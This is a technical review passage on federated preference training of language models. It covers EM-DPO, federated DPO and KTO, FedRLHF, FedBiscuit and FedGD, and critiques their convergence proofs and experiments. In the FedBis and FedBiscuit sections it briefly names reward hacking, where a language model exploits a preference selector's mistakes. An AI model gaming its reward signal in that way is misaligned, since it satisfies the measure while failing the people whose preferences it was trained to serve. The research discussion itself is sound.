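Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO centrally, with simulated users. In one test, 1,500 users from four countries each answered 32 questions according to national survey results. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain (71.0% versus 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% versus 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The researchers used the evaluation data to choose the best of EM-DPO's models for each country, which gave EM-DPO an advantage in the comparison.

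A second test used three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and collected one label per user. When users chose among three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both opposite types, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained on plentiful data with known types reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%. In theory, three-way choices are enough to identify the types, but most of the gap between the models trained on those choices and the models trained with known types remained.

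*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne and Polak, 2025) proposes a related mixture in which the weight given to each model can depend on the input. This helps if the prompt shows what kind of person is asking. When two people with different tastes type the same question, the system still needs information from their earlier labels to tell them apart.

### What federated methods assume about annotators

Federated methods differ in how they handle disagreement, but most of those that adapt to clients make some of the following assumptions.

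- One client is one annotator. Koo and colleagues' hidden variable and Jiang and Sarkar's private adapters both belong to a client. A federated EM-DPO would make the same assumption, with severe effects on a hospital whose clinicians are split. If 60 of its 100 labels favor brief answers, the two models above would assign the hospital to the brief type with odds of about 23 million to one, and the 40 other labels would train the wrong model. The hospital could avoid this by estimating a type for each clinician, if it knows who gave which label.
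- Preferences are stable. EM-DPO multiplies the probabilities of old and new labels alike. If a user switches from brief to detailed answers halfway through, the two halves cancel and the user appears to belong to neither type.
- Types are few. FedBiscuit and EM-DPO both need enough clients per type to train a model. Two independent either-or tastes produce four types, as in Kim and colleagues' synthetic data, and five such tastes produce 32. The 53 workers in the summarization data would then average fewer than two per type. Koo and colleagues avoid a fixed list of types by giving each client a vector, but the client still needs enough labels to determine it.

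## Training the language model itself across clients

The simplest way to learn from comparisons that stay on clients is to send each client a copy of the language model, train the copies there and average them. This needs no separate reward model and no information about who the annotators are. But one shared model still has to answer everyone, so conflicting labels lead to a compromise that depends partly on technical settings such as the number of local steps.

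### Federated DPO

Ye and colleagues start federated DPO from a model that already follows instructions. Each client holds a set of prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. In each of 100 rounds, the server sends the current adapter to two of the five clients, and each trains its copy for 10 steps with the DPO loss. The server then averages the two adapters, weighting each by its client's number of comparisons.

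The starting model also serves as the reference model in the loss and stays frozen for the whole run. A client doesn't need to store a second model, because it can compute the reference probabilities with the adapter switched off. If the server replaced the reference with the latest shared model after each round, every margin would restart at zero, and labels the model had already learned would affect the update as strongly as new ones.

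Averaging the clients' adapters is not quite the same as averaging the corrections they have learned, because the correction to a weight matrix is the product BA and the server averages B and A separately. If B and A were single numbers, one client could end with B = 1 and A = 1 and another with B = −1 and A = −1. Both would have learned a correction of 1, but the averaged B and A would both be 0, making the shared correction 0. In practice the error should be much smaller, because clients start each round from the same adapter and train it only briefly.

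The experiments used about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and 161,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt, so the researchers treated the highest-scoring one as preferred and a random one of the other three as dispreferred. Besides plain federated averaging, they tried FedProx, which penalizes local copies for moving away from the shared model; SCAFFOLD, which corrects the local gradients; and FedAvgM, which adds momentum on the server.

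| Training | Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) after UltraFeedback | Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.05 | 15.58% |
| One client alone | 4.35 | 31.35% |
| FedAvg | 4.52 | 39.04% |
| FedProx | 4.46 | 19.23% |
| SCAFFOLD | 4.16 | 44.81% |
| FedAvgM | 4.39 | 42.88% |

Ye and colleagues write that every federated method beat local training on all the UltraFeedback measures, but SCAFFOLD scored below local training on MT-Bench. Plain averaging beat local training on both datasets. Part of that advantage may come from extra computation, since two clients working in parallel process twice as many comparisons per round as one.

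The researchers also split each dataset at random, so the clients had the same mix of prompts and judgments. The results suggest that clients with similar data gain from pooling it, but they don't show whether clients who disagree would also gain. Later work adds private adapters for clients who disagree or uses federated DPO as a baseline for selectors.

### Labels on single responses

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but chatbot users usually see one answer and at most click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can learn from such labels. It takes its name from two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In place of a second response, KTO compares the response's log-probability ratio with a reference value z, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model overall:

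u = β ( log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − z )

In the basic version, a response marked good has a loss of 1 − σ(u), and a response marked bad has a loss of σ(u).

Under KTO's loss, the minority's labels moderate the model less than they do under DPO's. If 70% of users mark a response good and 30% mark it bad, the average KTO loss is 0.7 × (1 − σ(u)) + 0.3 × σ(u), or 0.7 − 0.4σ(u). With z held fixed, this keeps falling as u grows, so the optimum is to favor the response without limit. In practice, the model stops short of that extreme because KTO's gradient shrinks as u grows. On a pair with a 70/30 split, the DPO loss is lowest where the model's preference matches the split.

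Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on Chatbot Arena data with one client per user. They trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, with adapters and seven rules for combining the clients' updates. For KTO, they split each comparison into one response marked good and one marked bad. In a further version, they shuffled these single responses among clients at random, keeping the number per client the same, so that the two halves of a comparison usually ended up on different clients. DPO can't use such data. Another language model, JudgeLM-13B, scored the conversations. These are the averages over the seven rules:

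| | MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | Vicuna instructions (out of 10) | AdvBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.51 | 7.51 | 9.62% |
| DPO | 8.03 | 7.86 | 11.81% |
| KTO | 8.39 | 8.33 | 13.90% |
| KTO, shuffled | 8.25 | 8.31 | 14.73% |

KTO beat DPO in all 21 combinations of rule and benchmark, and shuffled KTO in 20. These results aren't independent, because all 21 share the same training data and the 14 conversation scores come from one judge. The researchers report no repeated runs. The benchmarks measure general quality and safety, not whether any user got more of the answers that user prefers.

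Random shuffling mixes the users' labels and makes the clients more alike, so the shuffled version doesn't show that KTO copes with heterogeneous clients, although Spadea and Seneviratne take it as evidence of this. It does test whether KTO works without pairs, and the result is encouraging. But the labels came from comparisons, and a reader may have given a losing response a thumbs-up if they had seen it on its own.

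Unpaired labels suit clients that collect feedback during ordinary use, because the device doesn't have to generate a second answer and the user doesn't have to read one. They work less well when annotators differ in strictness, which cancels out in comparisons but affects single labels. A user who marks nearly everything bad pushes the model away from responses that the same user may prefer to every alternative.

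### Client drift

Client drift occurs when local copies of the model move away from the shared optimum between uploads. It is easy to see in a model with a single parameter, the margin m between responses A and B.

Suppose one client has a weight of 0.7 and always picks A, while another has a weight of 0.3 and always picks B. The pooled loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to log-odds of m = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Training converges to this point if each client takes one small step per round.

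Now let the clients take many tiny steps before each upload, with a total step length T (the step size times the number of steps). The first client's margin grows at the rate 1/(1 + eᵐ). Integrating this gives

m_end + exp(m_end) = m_start + exp(m_start) + T

and the same equation holds for the second client with the sign of m reversed. From m = 0 with T = 10, the copies reach 2.18 and −2.18, and their weighted average is 0.87. The next round gives 1.06, and the process settles near 1.13. From then on, each round takes the copies to 2.47 and −1.98, and averaging brings them back to 1.13.

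| Total step length per round | Margin where training settles | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 70% |
| 10 | 1.13 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.89 | 87% |

The minority client loses influence during a round because its gradient shrinks faster than the majority client's. At the pooled optimum, the weighted gradients balance, with 0.7 × 0.3 for the majority and 0.3 × 0.7 for the minority. Over a round with T = 10, the majority client's gradient weight falls from 0.30 to 0.08, a factor of 3.5, while the minority client's falls from 0.70 to 0.12, a factor of 6. The minority client's early steps are large, so its copy of the model soon predicts its own labels easily, and its later steps are small. With equal client weights, the two copies move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the margin stays at 0 for any step length.

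Drift can also favor the minority. In the earlier example with reward differences of +1 and −3, it moved the margin toward the minority, whose preference was stronger but had a finite optimum. A developer who lengthens local training to reduce communication may therefore unintentionally shift the balance between groups, in a direction that depends on how consistently each group chooses.

### Convergence theory for distributed DPO

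Jiang analyzes how drift affects federated DPO using a simplified, log-linear policy. The probability of each next token is proportional to exp(θ · φ), where φ is a fixed list of features of the text so far and the candidate token, and θ holds the trained weights. This resembles training only the last layer of a language model. The simplification allows explicit formulas for two constants that convergence proofs usually leave unspecified. C bounds how fast the gradient changes, and s² bounds the noise from using a random batch of comparisons. Both are proportional to the length of the response. Since the permitted step size is proportional to 1/C, it shrinks tenfold when responses are ten times as long.

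Disagreement enters through an assumption of bounded gradient diversity. For N clients with losses Lᵢ and pooled loss L, at every θ,

(1/N) Σ ‖∇L(θ) − ∇Lᵢ(θ)‖² ≤ κ²

If seven of ten equally weighted clients always pick A and the other three always pick B, the two groups' gradients in the one-parameter model differ by exactly 1 at every m. The pooled gradient is 0.3 away from the majority's and 0.7 away from the minority's, so κ² is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If all ten clients agreed, κ² would be 0.

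A positive κ² doesn't prove a conflict, though. Clients who ask about cooking and clients who ask about tax law also have different gradients early in training, even if a single reward function would satisfy them all. In that case, the differences could vanish at the optimum, whereas differences caused by opposite labels would remain. κ² can't distinguish the two cases because it has to bound the gradient differences at every θ.

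With R rounds, S participating clients, E local steps and step size η, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the pooled loss by the sum of four terms:

| Term | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 2(L(θ₀) − L*) / (ηER) | Distance from the starting loss to the lowest possible loss, L* | More rounds or local steps, larger steps |
| 8Cηs² / S | Noise from random batches | More clients, smaller steps |
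| 16C²η²Eκ² | Client drift | Fewer local steps, smaller steps |
| 16C²η²E²s² / S | Noise that builds up during local training | All of these: more clients, fewer local steps, smaller steps |

If the step size shrinks like 1/√R, all four terms go to zero. The number of rounds needed to bring the squared gradient down to ε then grows like 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many rounds.

The proof doesn't fully support the drift term. Jiang first derives a bound with the constant 2κ² in its place, then argues that for a small enough step size this constant is smaller than other terms in the bound. That can't be right, because those terms go to zero with the step size and eventually fall below any fixed positive constant. The bound with the constant is too weak to be informative. For the ten clients, 2κ² is 0.42, while the squared gradient of an untrained model at m = 0 is 0.04, so the guarantee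 already holds before training begins. The constant is probably an artifact of a loose proof, because with one local step and full participation, federated averaging follows the pooled gradient exactly, however much the clients disagree.

A companion theorem claims a lower bound for every algorithm, but its argument shows only a danger of long local training with few clients. The theorem states that any algorithm that draws at most S clients per round and takes at most E local steps must, in the worst case, keep an error of order Eκ²/S or s/√(SR). But an algorithm allowed E steps can take just one, so the unavoidable error can't grow with E. An error of Eκ²/S that no number of rounds removes would also contradict the upper bound, whose terms all vanish as the steps shrink. In the theorem's construction, two equal halves of the clients pull θ toward opposite points. Their losses are quadratic,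 so a client's pull grows with distance, while the pull of a DPO label is bounded.

Jiang also describes a version without a server, in which each client averages its parameters with those of its neighbors in a network and then takes a gradient step. The objective counts all clients equally. The noise and diversity terms are divided by 1 − ρ², where ρ measures how slowly information spreads. For five clients, 1 − ρ² is 1 if everyone is connected to everyone, 0.71 for a ring and 0.24 for a chain, so these terms are about four times as large for a chain as for a fully connected network.

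Jiang trained DistilGPT-2, which has about 82 million parameters, on SHP and HH-RLHF for 80 rounds. On SHP, the remaining gap to a stationary point was about 0.87 with 1 local step, 0.10 with 3 and 0.04 with 6. Jiang explains that the drift term is negligible at a step size of 0.0001. The clients held separate slices of 120 comparisons, which doesn't by itself make their preferences differ, so these runs hardly test the effect of disagreement.

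Some of the claimed confirmations are also weak. With S = 1, 3 and 5 participating clients, the gap was about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.10. Jiang describes these values as lying on a straight line in 1/S, but a line through the first two would predict 0.24 for five clients. In the version without a server, the copies' mean squared distance from their average was about ten times as large in a star-shaped network as in a ring, although the star should have kept them closer together. Jiang attributes this to the special role of the hub among only five nodes.

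### Convergence and the individual client

Even a flawless convergence theorem would guarantee only that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the pooled loss is zero. Each client's own gradient can still be nonzero there, as long as the gradients cancel when pooled.

In the drift example, both clients start with a loss of 0.69. At the pooled optimum of 0.85, the majority client's loss falls to 0.36 and the minority client's rises to 1.20. Drift to 1.13 raises the minority's loss further, to 1.41. With equal weights, the untrained model is already stationary, so training converges at once and neither client's loss improves.

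Jiang reports gradients and pooled losses but no results for individual clients. A test by Ye and colleagues gives some evidence about individual clients, though it used example answers instead of preferences. Its four clients held data on general instructions, mathematics, code and finance, respectively. The shared model had the best average rank across the four subjects, but three of the clients did better in their own subject by training alone. In finance, the client's own model scored 0.834 and the shared one 0.805. Those three clients did better alone even though the clients' data didn't conflict, since a prompt about finance looks quite different from one about code.

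### Reinforcement learning on the client

FedRLHF, the method of Fan and colleagues, replaces stored comparisons with feedback on what the model does during training. In each round, a client receives the shared model, lets it act or write, and collects feedback. The reward is

R_k = R_k⁰ + λH_k

where R_k⁰ is a basic reward such as fluency, H_k is the client's feedback, and λ sets the weight of the feedback. The client takes several reinforcement-learning steps and uploads the change to its model, and the server averages the changes with equal weights.

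The client needs enough feedback to score new responses, often through its own reward model, and the 13 comparisons on a phone may be too few. The scale of a client's rewards also affects its influence on the shared model. With a plain policy gradient, doubling all the rewards doubles the client's update. DPO limits this effect because its gradient weight never exceeds β.

The convergence theorem concerns J, the expected total reward averaged over all clients. It assumes that the gradient can be small only where J is close to its maximum (the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition), which Fan and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning. After T rounds with K clients, the expected shortfall from the best possible J is at most

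(C/μT)(J* − J₀) + (G² + s²)/(2μK) + (C/μ)λH_max

Here μ comes from the assumption, G bounds the size of the clients' gradients, and H_max bounds the feedback. The initial shortfall shrinks with more rounds. The last term remains regardless of the number of rounds or clients, so the guarantee is weaker when feedback has more influence.

The middle term is doubtful. The proof gets its factor of 1/K by treating the clients' updates as independent with an average of zero, so that they cancel as random noise would. The gradients themselves don't cancel this way. If every client sends the same update, the average is that update for any K. None of the terms measures how strongly the clients' rewards conflict.

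To analyze the trade-off between shared performance and personalization, Fan and colleagues define a client's personalization score P_k as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the client's model and the shared one. They prove that the shared model's average basic reward is at least the average that the clients' own models earn, minus a constant times the average of √P_k. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the constant is 283, while total rewards can only range from −10 to 10. If all clients have the same score, the bound is therefore uninformative once that score exceeds about 0.005.

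They also derive that as λ grows, personalization increases at a rate of order λ² and shared performance falls at a rate of order λ. These rates are best read as limits on the change, because a larger λ would not necessarily hurt anyone if everyone's feedback agreed with the basic reward. The next broadcast replaces each client's local model with the shared one, so personalization is temporary unless clients keep a copy of their local model.

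The MovieLens experiment used a small network, not a language model, to predict whether each of 10 users would give a film at least four stars. A program derived the feedback ("too high", "too low", "about right", or a preference between two films) from the users' actual ratings. Over five rounds, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. The rank correlation measuring how well the model captured each user's taste ranged from 0.06 to 0.61 across users. The network received the user's ID as an input, so a single shared model could learn opposite tastes for different people, which a language model given only the prompt can't do.

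In the IMDb experiment, five clients trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. Each client's reward combined positive sentiment, weighted from 0.1 to 0.9, with fluency, which received the remaining weight. In a single run, the average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds and overtook centralized training after roughly 1,500 samples. The combined reward followed sentiment more closely for clients that gave sentiment more weight, which Fan and colleagues interpret as personalization. Much of this follows from how the reward is defined, because a client with a weight of 0.9 has a combined reward that is 90% sentiment. All five clients rewarded both positive sentiment and fluency, and differed only in how much weight they gave each.

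## Grouping clients, or giving all of them one starting model

When clients disagree, a developer can sort them into groups with similar preferences and train one model per group. FedBiscuit does this with binary selectors. Alternatively, the developer can give all clients the same starting model, which each client then adjusts with a few training steps. FedGD, which Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, takes this approach, and its experiments cast doubt on whether grouping helps at all. Both methods build on FedBis, which trains a single selector for everyone.

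### FedBis: one selector for all clients

Federated DPO requires every client to train a copy of the language model. Wu and colleagues keep the language model on the server and have the clients train only a selector:

1. Each client collects comparisons.
2. The clients train the selector by federated averaging for 500 rounds.
3. The server takes prompts of its own, and the language model writes two or more responses to each. The selector labels every pair, so four responses yield six comparisons.
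4. The server trains the language model on these comparisons with DPO.

The selector can be much smaller than the language model. In the experiments, selectors had 0.5, 2 or 7 billion parameters, and even the smallest helped train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

The labelling step hides disagreement. If 55% of labels favor the brief answer, a well-trained selector gives it a probability of 0.55, but the server records only that the brief answer was preferred. DPO then trains on that label as if everyone had agreed. In federated DPO, the other 45% of labels would have reduced the margin between the two answers.

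Wu and colleagues name two other weaknesses. The clients' copies diverge when preferences differ, and the language model may learn to exploit the selector's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

### FedBiscuit: several selectors and a vote

FedBiscuit addresses both weaknesses with an odd number of selectors, three or five in the experiments. They share a frozen base model and differ only in their adapters. The server first trains each selector for 50 rounds on randomly drawn clients. All selectors start out identical, so after this warm-up they differ only because different clients happened to take part. Training then continues as follows:

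1. At regular intervals, the server sends all the selectors to all the clients. Each client computes every selector's average loss on comparisons that it has held back from training, and reports the results.
2. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss. If too many clients choose the same selector, it keeps as many as fit and moves the rest to their next-best choice, until group sizes differ by at most one.
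3. In the rounds that follow, the server draws clients at random. Each trains its own group's selector.

When training ends, the selectors vote on each pair of responses that the language model has written, and the majority decides the label.

The two reasons for having several selectors are in conflict. A vote protects against reward hacking if the selectors estimate the same preference and make different mistakes, but grouping makes them estimate different preferences. If two selectors favor brief answers and one favors detailed answers, the vote mostly reflects which preference more groups hold. Reward hacking is also less of a danger here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the selectors label a fixed set of responses and never score what the language model writes later.

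Grouping adds communication. With 53 clients, three selectors and regrouping every 50 rounds, the clients download 1,113 adapters on top of the 2,500 they download in ordinary rounds. Every client must also be online for each regrouping and set aside some comparisons for the loss estimate, which a client with only one comparison can't do.

Each selector also gets less training. Five of the 53 clients train in each round, so the 500 rounds, including the warm-ups, provide 2,500 local training runs, or about 833 for each of the three selectors. When FedBiscuit updates a selector, it also gives the weight of every client that did not train it that round to the selector's old parameters. On average, a selector therefore moves only about 3% of the way toward its clients' copies each round. If the code follows the published formula, the 350 rounds after the warm-ups move a selector about as far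 as 11 rounds of ordinary averaging.

### Equal groups and small minorities

Wu and colleagues want groups of equal size so that no selector goes untrained or overfits to a few clients. But when some tastes are more common than others, making the groups equal puts clients with different tastes in the same group.

Suppose 27 of 30 clients like brief answers, three like detailed ones, and there are three selectors. Even if the loss correctly identifies the minority, the server adds seven clients who like brief answers to their group. That group's selector learns that brief answers win 70% of the time, so all three selectors vote for brief answers.

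With U groups, a preference must be shared by more than 1/(2U) of all clients to dominate a group. This threshold is a sixth of the clients for three groups and a tenth for five. Even then, the minority's selector loses the vote two to one with three groups and four to one with five.

The vote can also go against a majority. If 12 of the 30 clients want more humor, and six of them are in each of two groups, their side wins two votes to one with 40% support. Clustering by loss makes this unlikely for the preference that separates the groups, because it puts like-minded clients together, but not for other preferences. If the groups formed around answer length, the vote on humor depends on how the clients who want more of it happen to be spread among the groups.

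The limit on group size applies to clients, not annotators, so a hospital with a hundred raters counts as one client, and so does a phone with one user.

### Results for FedBis and FedBiscuit

Wu and colleagues tested the methods on summarization and question answering. For summarization, a language model called Auto-J judged whether the summary of each of 6,553 Reddit posts was better than one written by a person. For question answering, they used AlpacaEval 2.0, which has GPT-4 Turbo compare answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers and corrects for length. The table gives win rates, with the best configuration for each of the two selector methods.

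| | Summaries, Gemma-2B | Summaries, LLaMA-2-7B | AlpacaEval, Gemma-2B | AlpacaEval, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.3% | 76.8% | 2.40% | 4.80% |
| Federated DPO | 49.0% | 77.0% | 3.28% | 4.98% |
| Best FedBis | 86.7% | 91.9% | 4.58% | 5.25% |
| Best FedBiscuit | 83.8% | 91.3% | 4.14% | 5.63% |

Both selector methods improved the summaries considerably. But these figures don't show that a selector is better than federated DPO, because the two approaches trained the language model on different responses. Federated DPO used the responses in the clients' datasets, which came from other models or from people. The selectors labelled responses that the language model itself had written, and in the summary task it wrote them for tens of thousands of additional prompts.

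Wu and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for federated DPO's poor result. Another baseline supports it. Ordinary federated fine-tuning on the clients' data reduced the summary win rate to about 28% for both language models, so imitating those responses seems to make the summaries worse by Auto-J's standards. A fair comparison would give both methods the same pairs. In the intended use, a model on the user's phone would generate the two responses. If that were the model being trained, federated DPO would also learn from the model's own responses, and the selector's advantage might shrink.

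The evidence for grouping is weaker still. On summaries, FedBis beat both sizes of FedBiscuit in four of the six combinations of selector and language model. For Gemma-2B, FedBis did best with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen selector, scoring 86.7% against 78.5% for FedBiscuit with three selectors. FedBiscuit did best with the Gemma selector, scoring 83.8% against 77.3% for FedBis. Replacing the Qwen selector with one three times its size lowered FedBis's score to 82.5%. Differences between the methods are therefore about as large as the unexplained effects of changing the selector.

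Wu and colleagues report errors of around 0.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval but don't define them. If they are independent standard errors, FedBiscuit's lead of 0.38 points with LLaMA-2-7B has a standard error of 0.47 points. Across three sources of prompts and two language models, FedBis and three-selector FedBiscuit each won three of the six comparisons. The paper's conclusion that FedBiscuit is better at question answering depends partly on picking the best of several configurations.

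Neither task tests strongly conflicting preferences. The annotators who judged summaries had met to reach a consensus, and the data for each question-answering client is a mixture of topics. The win rates also come from language-model judges, so a higher win rate doesn't show that any client's preferences were better met.

### A shared start for local fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues want a reward model for each client instead of one language model for everyone, and they measure how well each reward model predicts its client's labels. Each client receives the same starting model and fine-tunes it on its own comparisons without further communication. Kim and colleagues try to find the starting model that adapts best in a few steps.

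They first compared three kinds of starting model on their simulated data, in which 40 clients fall into four groups by whether they prefer elementary or PhD-level answers and humorous or non-humorous ones. The starting models were a centralized model trained on pooled data, a separate centralized model for each true group, and one federated average. They trained each for the equivalent of 200 rounds, then fine-tuned it locally in batches of 16 comparisons. "Corrected" in the table is the share of initially wrong predictions that were right after 10 local steps.

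| Starting model | Accuracy at start | After 10 steps | Average margin when wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 10, 10, 10 and 10** | | | | |
| Centralized, pooled | 50.5% | 52.2% | −15.8 | 21% |
| Centralized, true groups | 92.2% | 91.5% | −12.4 | 26% |
| Federated averaging | 50.4% | 93.5% | −2.3 | 92% |
| **Groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5** | | | | |
| Centralized, pooled | 59.9% | 60.5% | −19.4 | 20% |
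| Centralized, true groups | 92.1% | 91.5% | −11.8 | 26% |
| Federated averaging | 61.8% | 61.8% | −27.0 | 2% |
| Federated averaging, groups sampled equally | 55.0% | 92.4% | −3.7 | 91% |

With equal groups, the federated average starts at chance accuracy and overtakes the models trained on the true groups within 10 steps. After 400 rounds, its lead at 10 steps was only 0.3 points (92.5% to 92.2%), though it grew to 3.1 points after 80 steps. The 0.3-point lead is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.6 points for an accuracy near 92% on 2,000 test comparisons (50 per client). The speed at which the federated average caught up is more striking than its lead, because it had no useful predictions of its own at the start.

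### How averaging could help

Kim and colleagues explain this by separating learning to detect a relevant difference between two responses from learning which side of it the client prefers. All clients benefit from detecting whether an answer is elementary or at PhD level, so averaging reinforces that ability. Their preferences are opposed and largely cancel, which leaves small margins that a client can quickly change.

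A model with just two parameters shows how this could work. Let the margin between an elementary and a PhD-level response be

m = a · b

where a is how strongly the model detects the difference and b is the side it takes. Start at a = 1 and b = 0, and let two clients with opposite tastes each take three gradient steps of size 0.5. The first step changes only b, to 0.25 on one client and −0.25 on the other, because the gradient for a is proportional to b. From the second step on, a increases on both clients, since better detection now helps each of them fit its own labels. They end with a = 1.14 and b = ±0.67, and the average is a = 1.14 and b = 0.

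Over many rounds, a keeps growing while b stays at 0, which makes the model easier to personalize. One local step from b = 0 produces a margin of 0.25a², which is 0.25 when a is 1 and 4 when a is 4.

In this example, training on both clients' labels in the same batch achieves nothing. The gradients for b cancel at every step, so b stays at 0 and a never starts to grow. Averaging after a single local step has the same result. The benefit comes from client drift, which lets each copy fit its own client's labels before the server averages the copies.

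Experiments with the full model fit this account. Kim (2026), the first author of the FedGD paper, had varied the number of local steps per round in a dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*. Federated and centralized training gave similar results with one step, and the advantage of federated training grew as the number of steps rose to 5, 15 and 30. Kim and colleagues add that this advantage largely disappeared at a learning rate ten times lower. In the two-parameter model, a step size ten times smaller reduces the growth of *a* by a factor of almost 80.

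### Is averaging the cause, or are small margins enough?

The centralized model is badly overfitted, so its results are not the best that pooled training can do. With four equal and opposed groups, the pooled loss on new pairs is lowest when every margin is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69 per comparison. The centralized model's average margin of −15.8 on the half of the pairs that it gets wrong implies an average test loss of at least 7.8.

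Memorization is a likely reason. With the settings in Kim's dissertation, centralized training passes over the data about ten times. No pair seems to have contradictory labels, so the model could have memorized every label. This would also explain why local fine-tuning hardly helps, since a model that already reproduces a client's training labels has little left to learn from them. Measuring the model's accuracy on the training data before fine-tuning would test this explanation.

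Across all seven models in the table, the larger a model's average margin on its wrong predictions, the fewer of them local fine-tuning corrected. Averaging alone didn't guarantee small margins. With unequal groups, the federated model had larger margins than the centralized one after 200 rounds, and local fine-tuning corrected even fewer of its mistakes.

Small margins aren't enough either. A selector with no shared training presumably starts with small margins too, yet its accuracy was only 50.0% after 10 local steps and 58.1% after 80. A good starting point seems to need both useful features and small margins. It is unknown whether centralized training could also produce both. A stronger baseline would stop training when the loss on held-out comparisons is lowest, or penalize large margins.

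Even if averaging is essential, the data don't have to stay on the clients. A developer who has everyone's comparisons and knows which user made each one could run the same rounds on a single server and get the same starting model. The experiments compare two training procedures, and the better one can also be run without collecting the data.

### Unequal groups and FedGD

When the four groups have 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, 30 clients prefer elementary answers and 10 prefer PhD-level ones. After 200 rounds, the shared model predicted 98% of the labels of clients who like elementary, humorous answers, but only about 10% for clients with the opposite tastes. Kim and colleagues attribute this to opposing preferences only partly canceling out, which leaves a model that fits the majority's preferences.

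That explanation is incomplete, because the model also favored humor, on which the clients are split 20 to 20. Each round draws five clients, so one side always outnumbers the other. Opposing updates may therefore not cancel even when the population is evenly split.

Conversely, a single averaged model can still be the best start when groups are unequal, as it was in Kim's dissertation with groups of 5, 15, 15 and 5. Those groups add up to an even 20-to-20 split on both tastes. The result seems to depend on whether people are evenly divided on each taste, not on whether every combination of tastes is equally common.

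More training also removed most of the problem. After 10 local steps, plain averaging with groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 reached 90.6% when trained for 400 rounds, compared with 61.8% when trained for 200. The pooled optimum for a 30-to-10 split is a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1, which helps to explain the improvement, because the margins of 27 after 200 rounds were far from where training should end. The poor result at 200 rounds appears to be temporary, and Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows training rather than preventing it.

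Their remedy, FedGD, finds the groups first and then uses them only to decide which clients to draw:

1. During the first 200 of 400 rounds, the server maintains four temporary models and a reference model. Clients begin in random groups.
2. Every 20 rounds, each client joins the model with the lowest loss on its held-out comparisons. All four models then restart from the reference model, so that none keeps what it learned from its former clients.
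3. Between these reassignments, the server draws clients so that each group is equally represented. It updates each temporary model from its own group and sets the reference model to the plain average of all the returned copies.
4. After 200 rounds, the server fixes the groups and discards the models. It trains a new shared model from scratch for another 200 rounds, again drawing equally from the groups.
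5. In these later rounds, the server averages the copies within each group by amount of data, then gives each group's average equal weight.
6. Every client receives the shared model and fine-tunes it.

The fresh start in step 4 matters because the early groups are unreliable. With equal groups, continuing from the reference model gave 88.0% after 10 local steps, while a fresh start gave 94.6%. With unequal groups, the figures were 91.0% and 92.4%.

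FedGD recovered the four true groups exactly, but it can perform well without doing so. With only two groups, it separated clients who prefer elementary answers from those who prefer PhD-level ones and still reached 91.0%. This is the only preference on which the population is unevenly split, and the two groups balance it. After 80 local steps, plain averaging and FedGD both reached 93.8%, so FedGD's advantage is that clients need fewer steps.

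FedGD and FedBiscuit both treat groups equally, but they affect minorities differently. FedBiscuit moves members of the majority into the minority's group to make the sizes match. FedGD leaves the minority's group intact and draws its members more often, so a client in a group of 5 takes part about three times as often as one in a group of 15. The drawback is that even a very small group has as much influence on the shared model as a large one, so a single client with erratic labels that ended up alone in a group would have as much influence as a group of 20.

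### Was the comparison with grouping fair?

Kim and colleagues also ran FedBiscuit on their data and let each client fine-tune the selector that suited it best. With four equal groups, FedBiscuit reached 66.9% after 10 steps, while plain averaging reached 92.5%. FedBiscuit's update rule may explain part of this gap. With 40 clients, five drawn per round and four selectors, each selector moves about 3% of the way toward its clients' copies each round. At that rate, the 380 rounds of grouped training amount to about 12 rounds of ordinary averaging, while the shared model had 400.

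A test in Kim's dissertation avoids this problem. It used the true groups from the start, trained each group's model with ordinary federated averaging, and gave every client the same amount of training on average as in the shared run. The group models performed better before fine-tuning, but the single shared model overtook them after a few local steps. This is better evidence that splitting the clients has a drawback, probably because each group's model learns from only a quarter of the data.

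### Real annotators

The only test with real people used the Reddit summary data, which had 34 annotators with 50 test comparisons each. After 240 local steps, FedGD predicted 64.4% of their labels, plain averaging 63.0%, centralized training 61.0% and FedBiscuit 57.1%. As in the simulation, FedGD and plain averaging did better than the other two, but FedGD's lead over plain averaging was 24 of 1,700 comparisons in a run with one random seed.

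Kim and colleagues report that accuracy varied across clients with a standard deviation of 6.8 points for FedGD and 9.1 for plain averaging. With 50 comparisons per client and an accuracy of 64%, chance alone would produce the same 6.8 points, so FedGD's spread is not evidence that the method works better for some annotators than for others.

FedGD also came first with two larger base models, by 1.8 points with Qwen-1.5B (70.3% to 68.5%) and 0.9 points with Gemma-2B (72.4% to 71.5%). Its lead with all three base models is mildly encouraging, although all three comparisons use the same annotators. Changing the base model had a much larger effect than equal sampling did.

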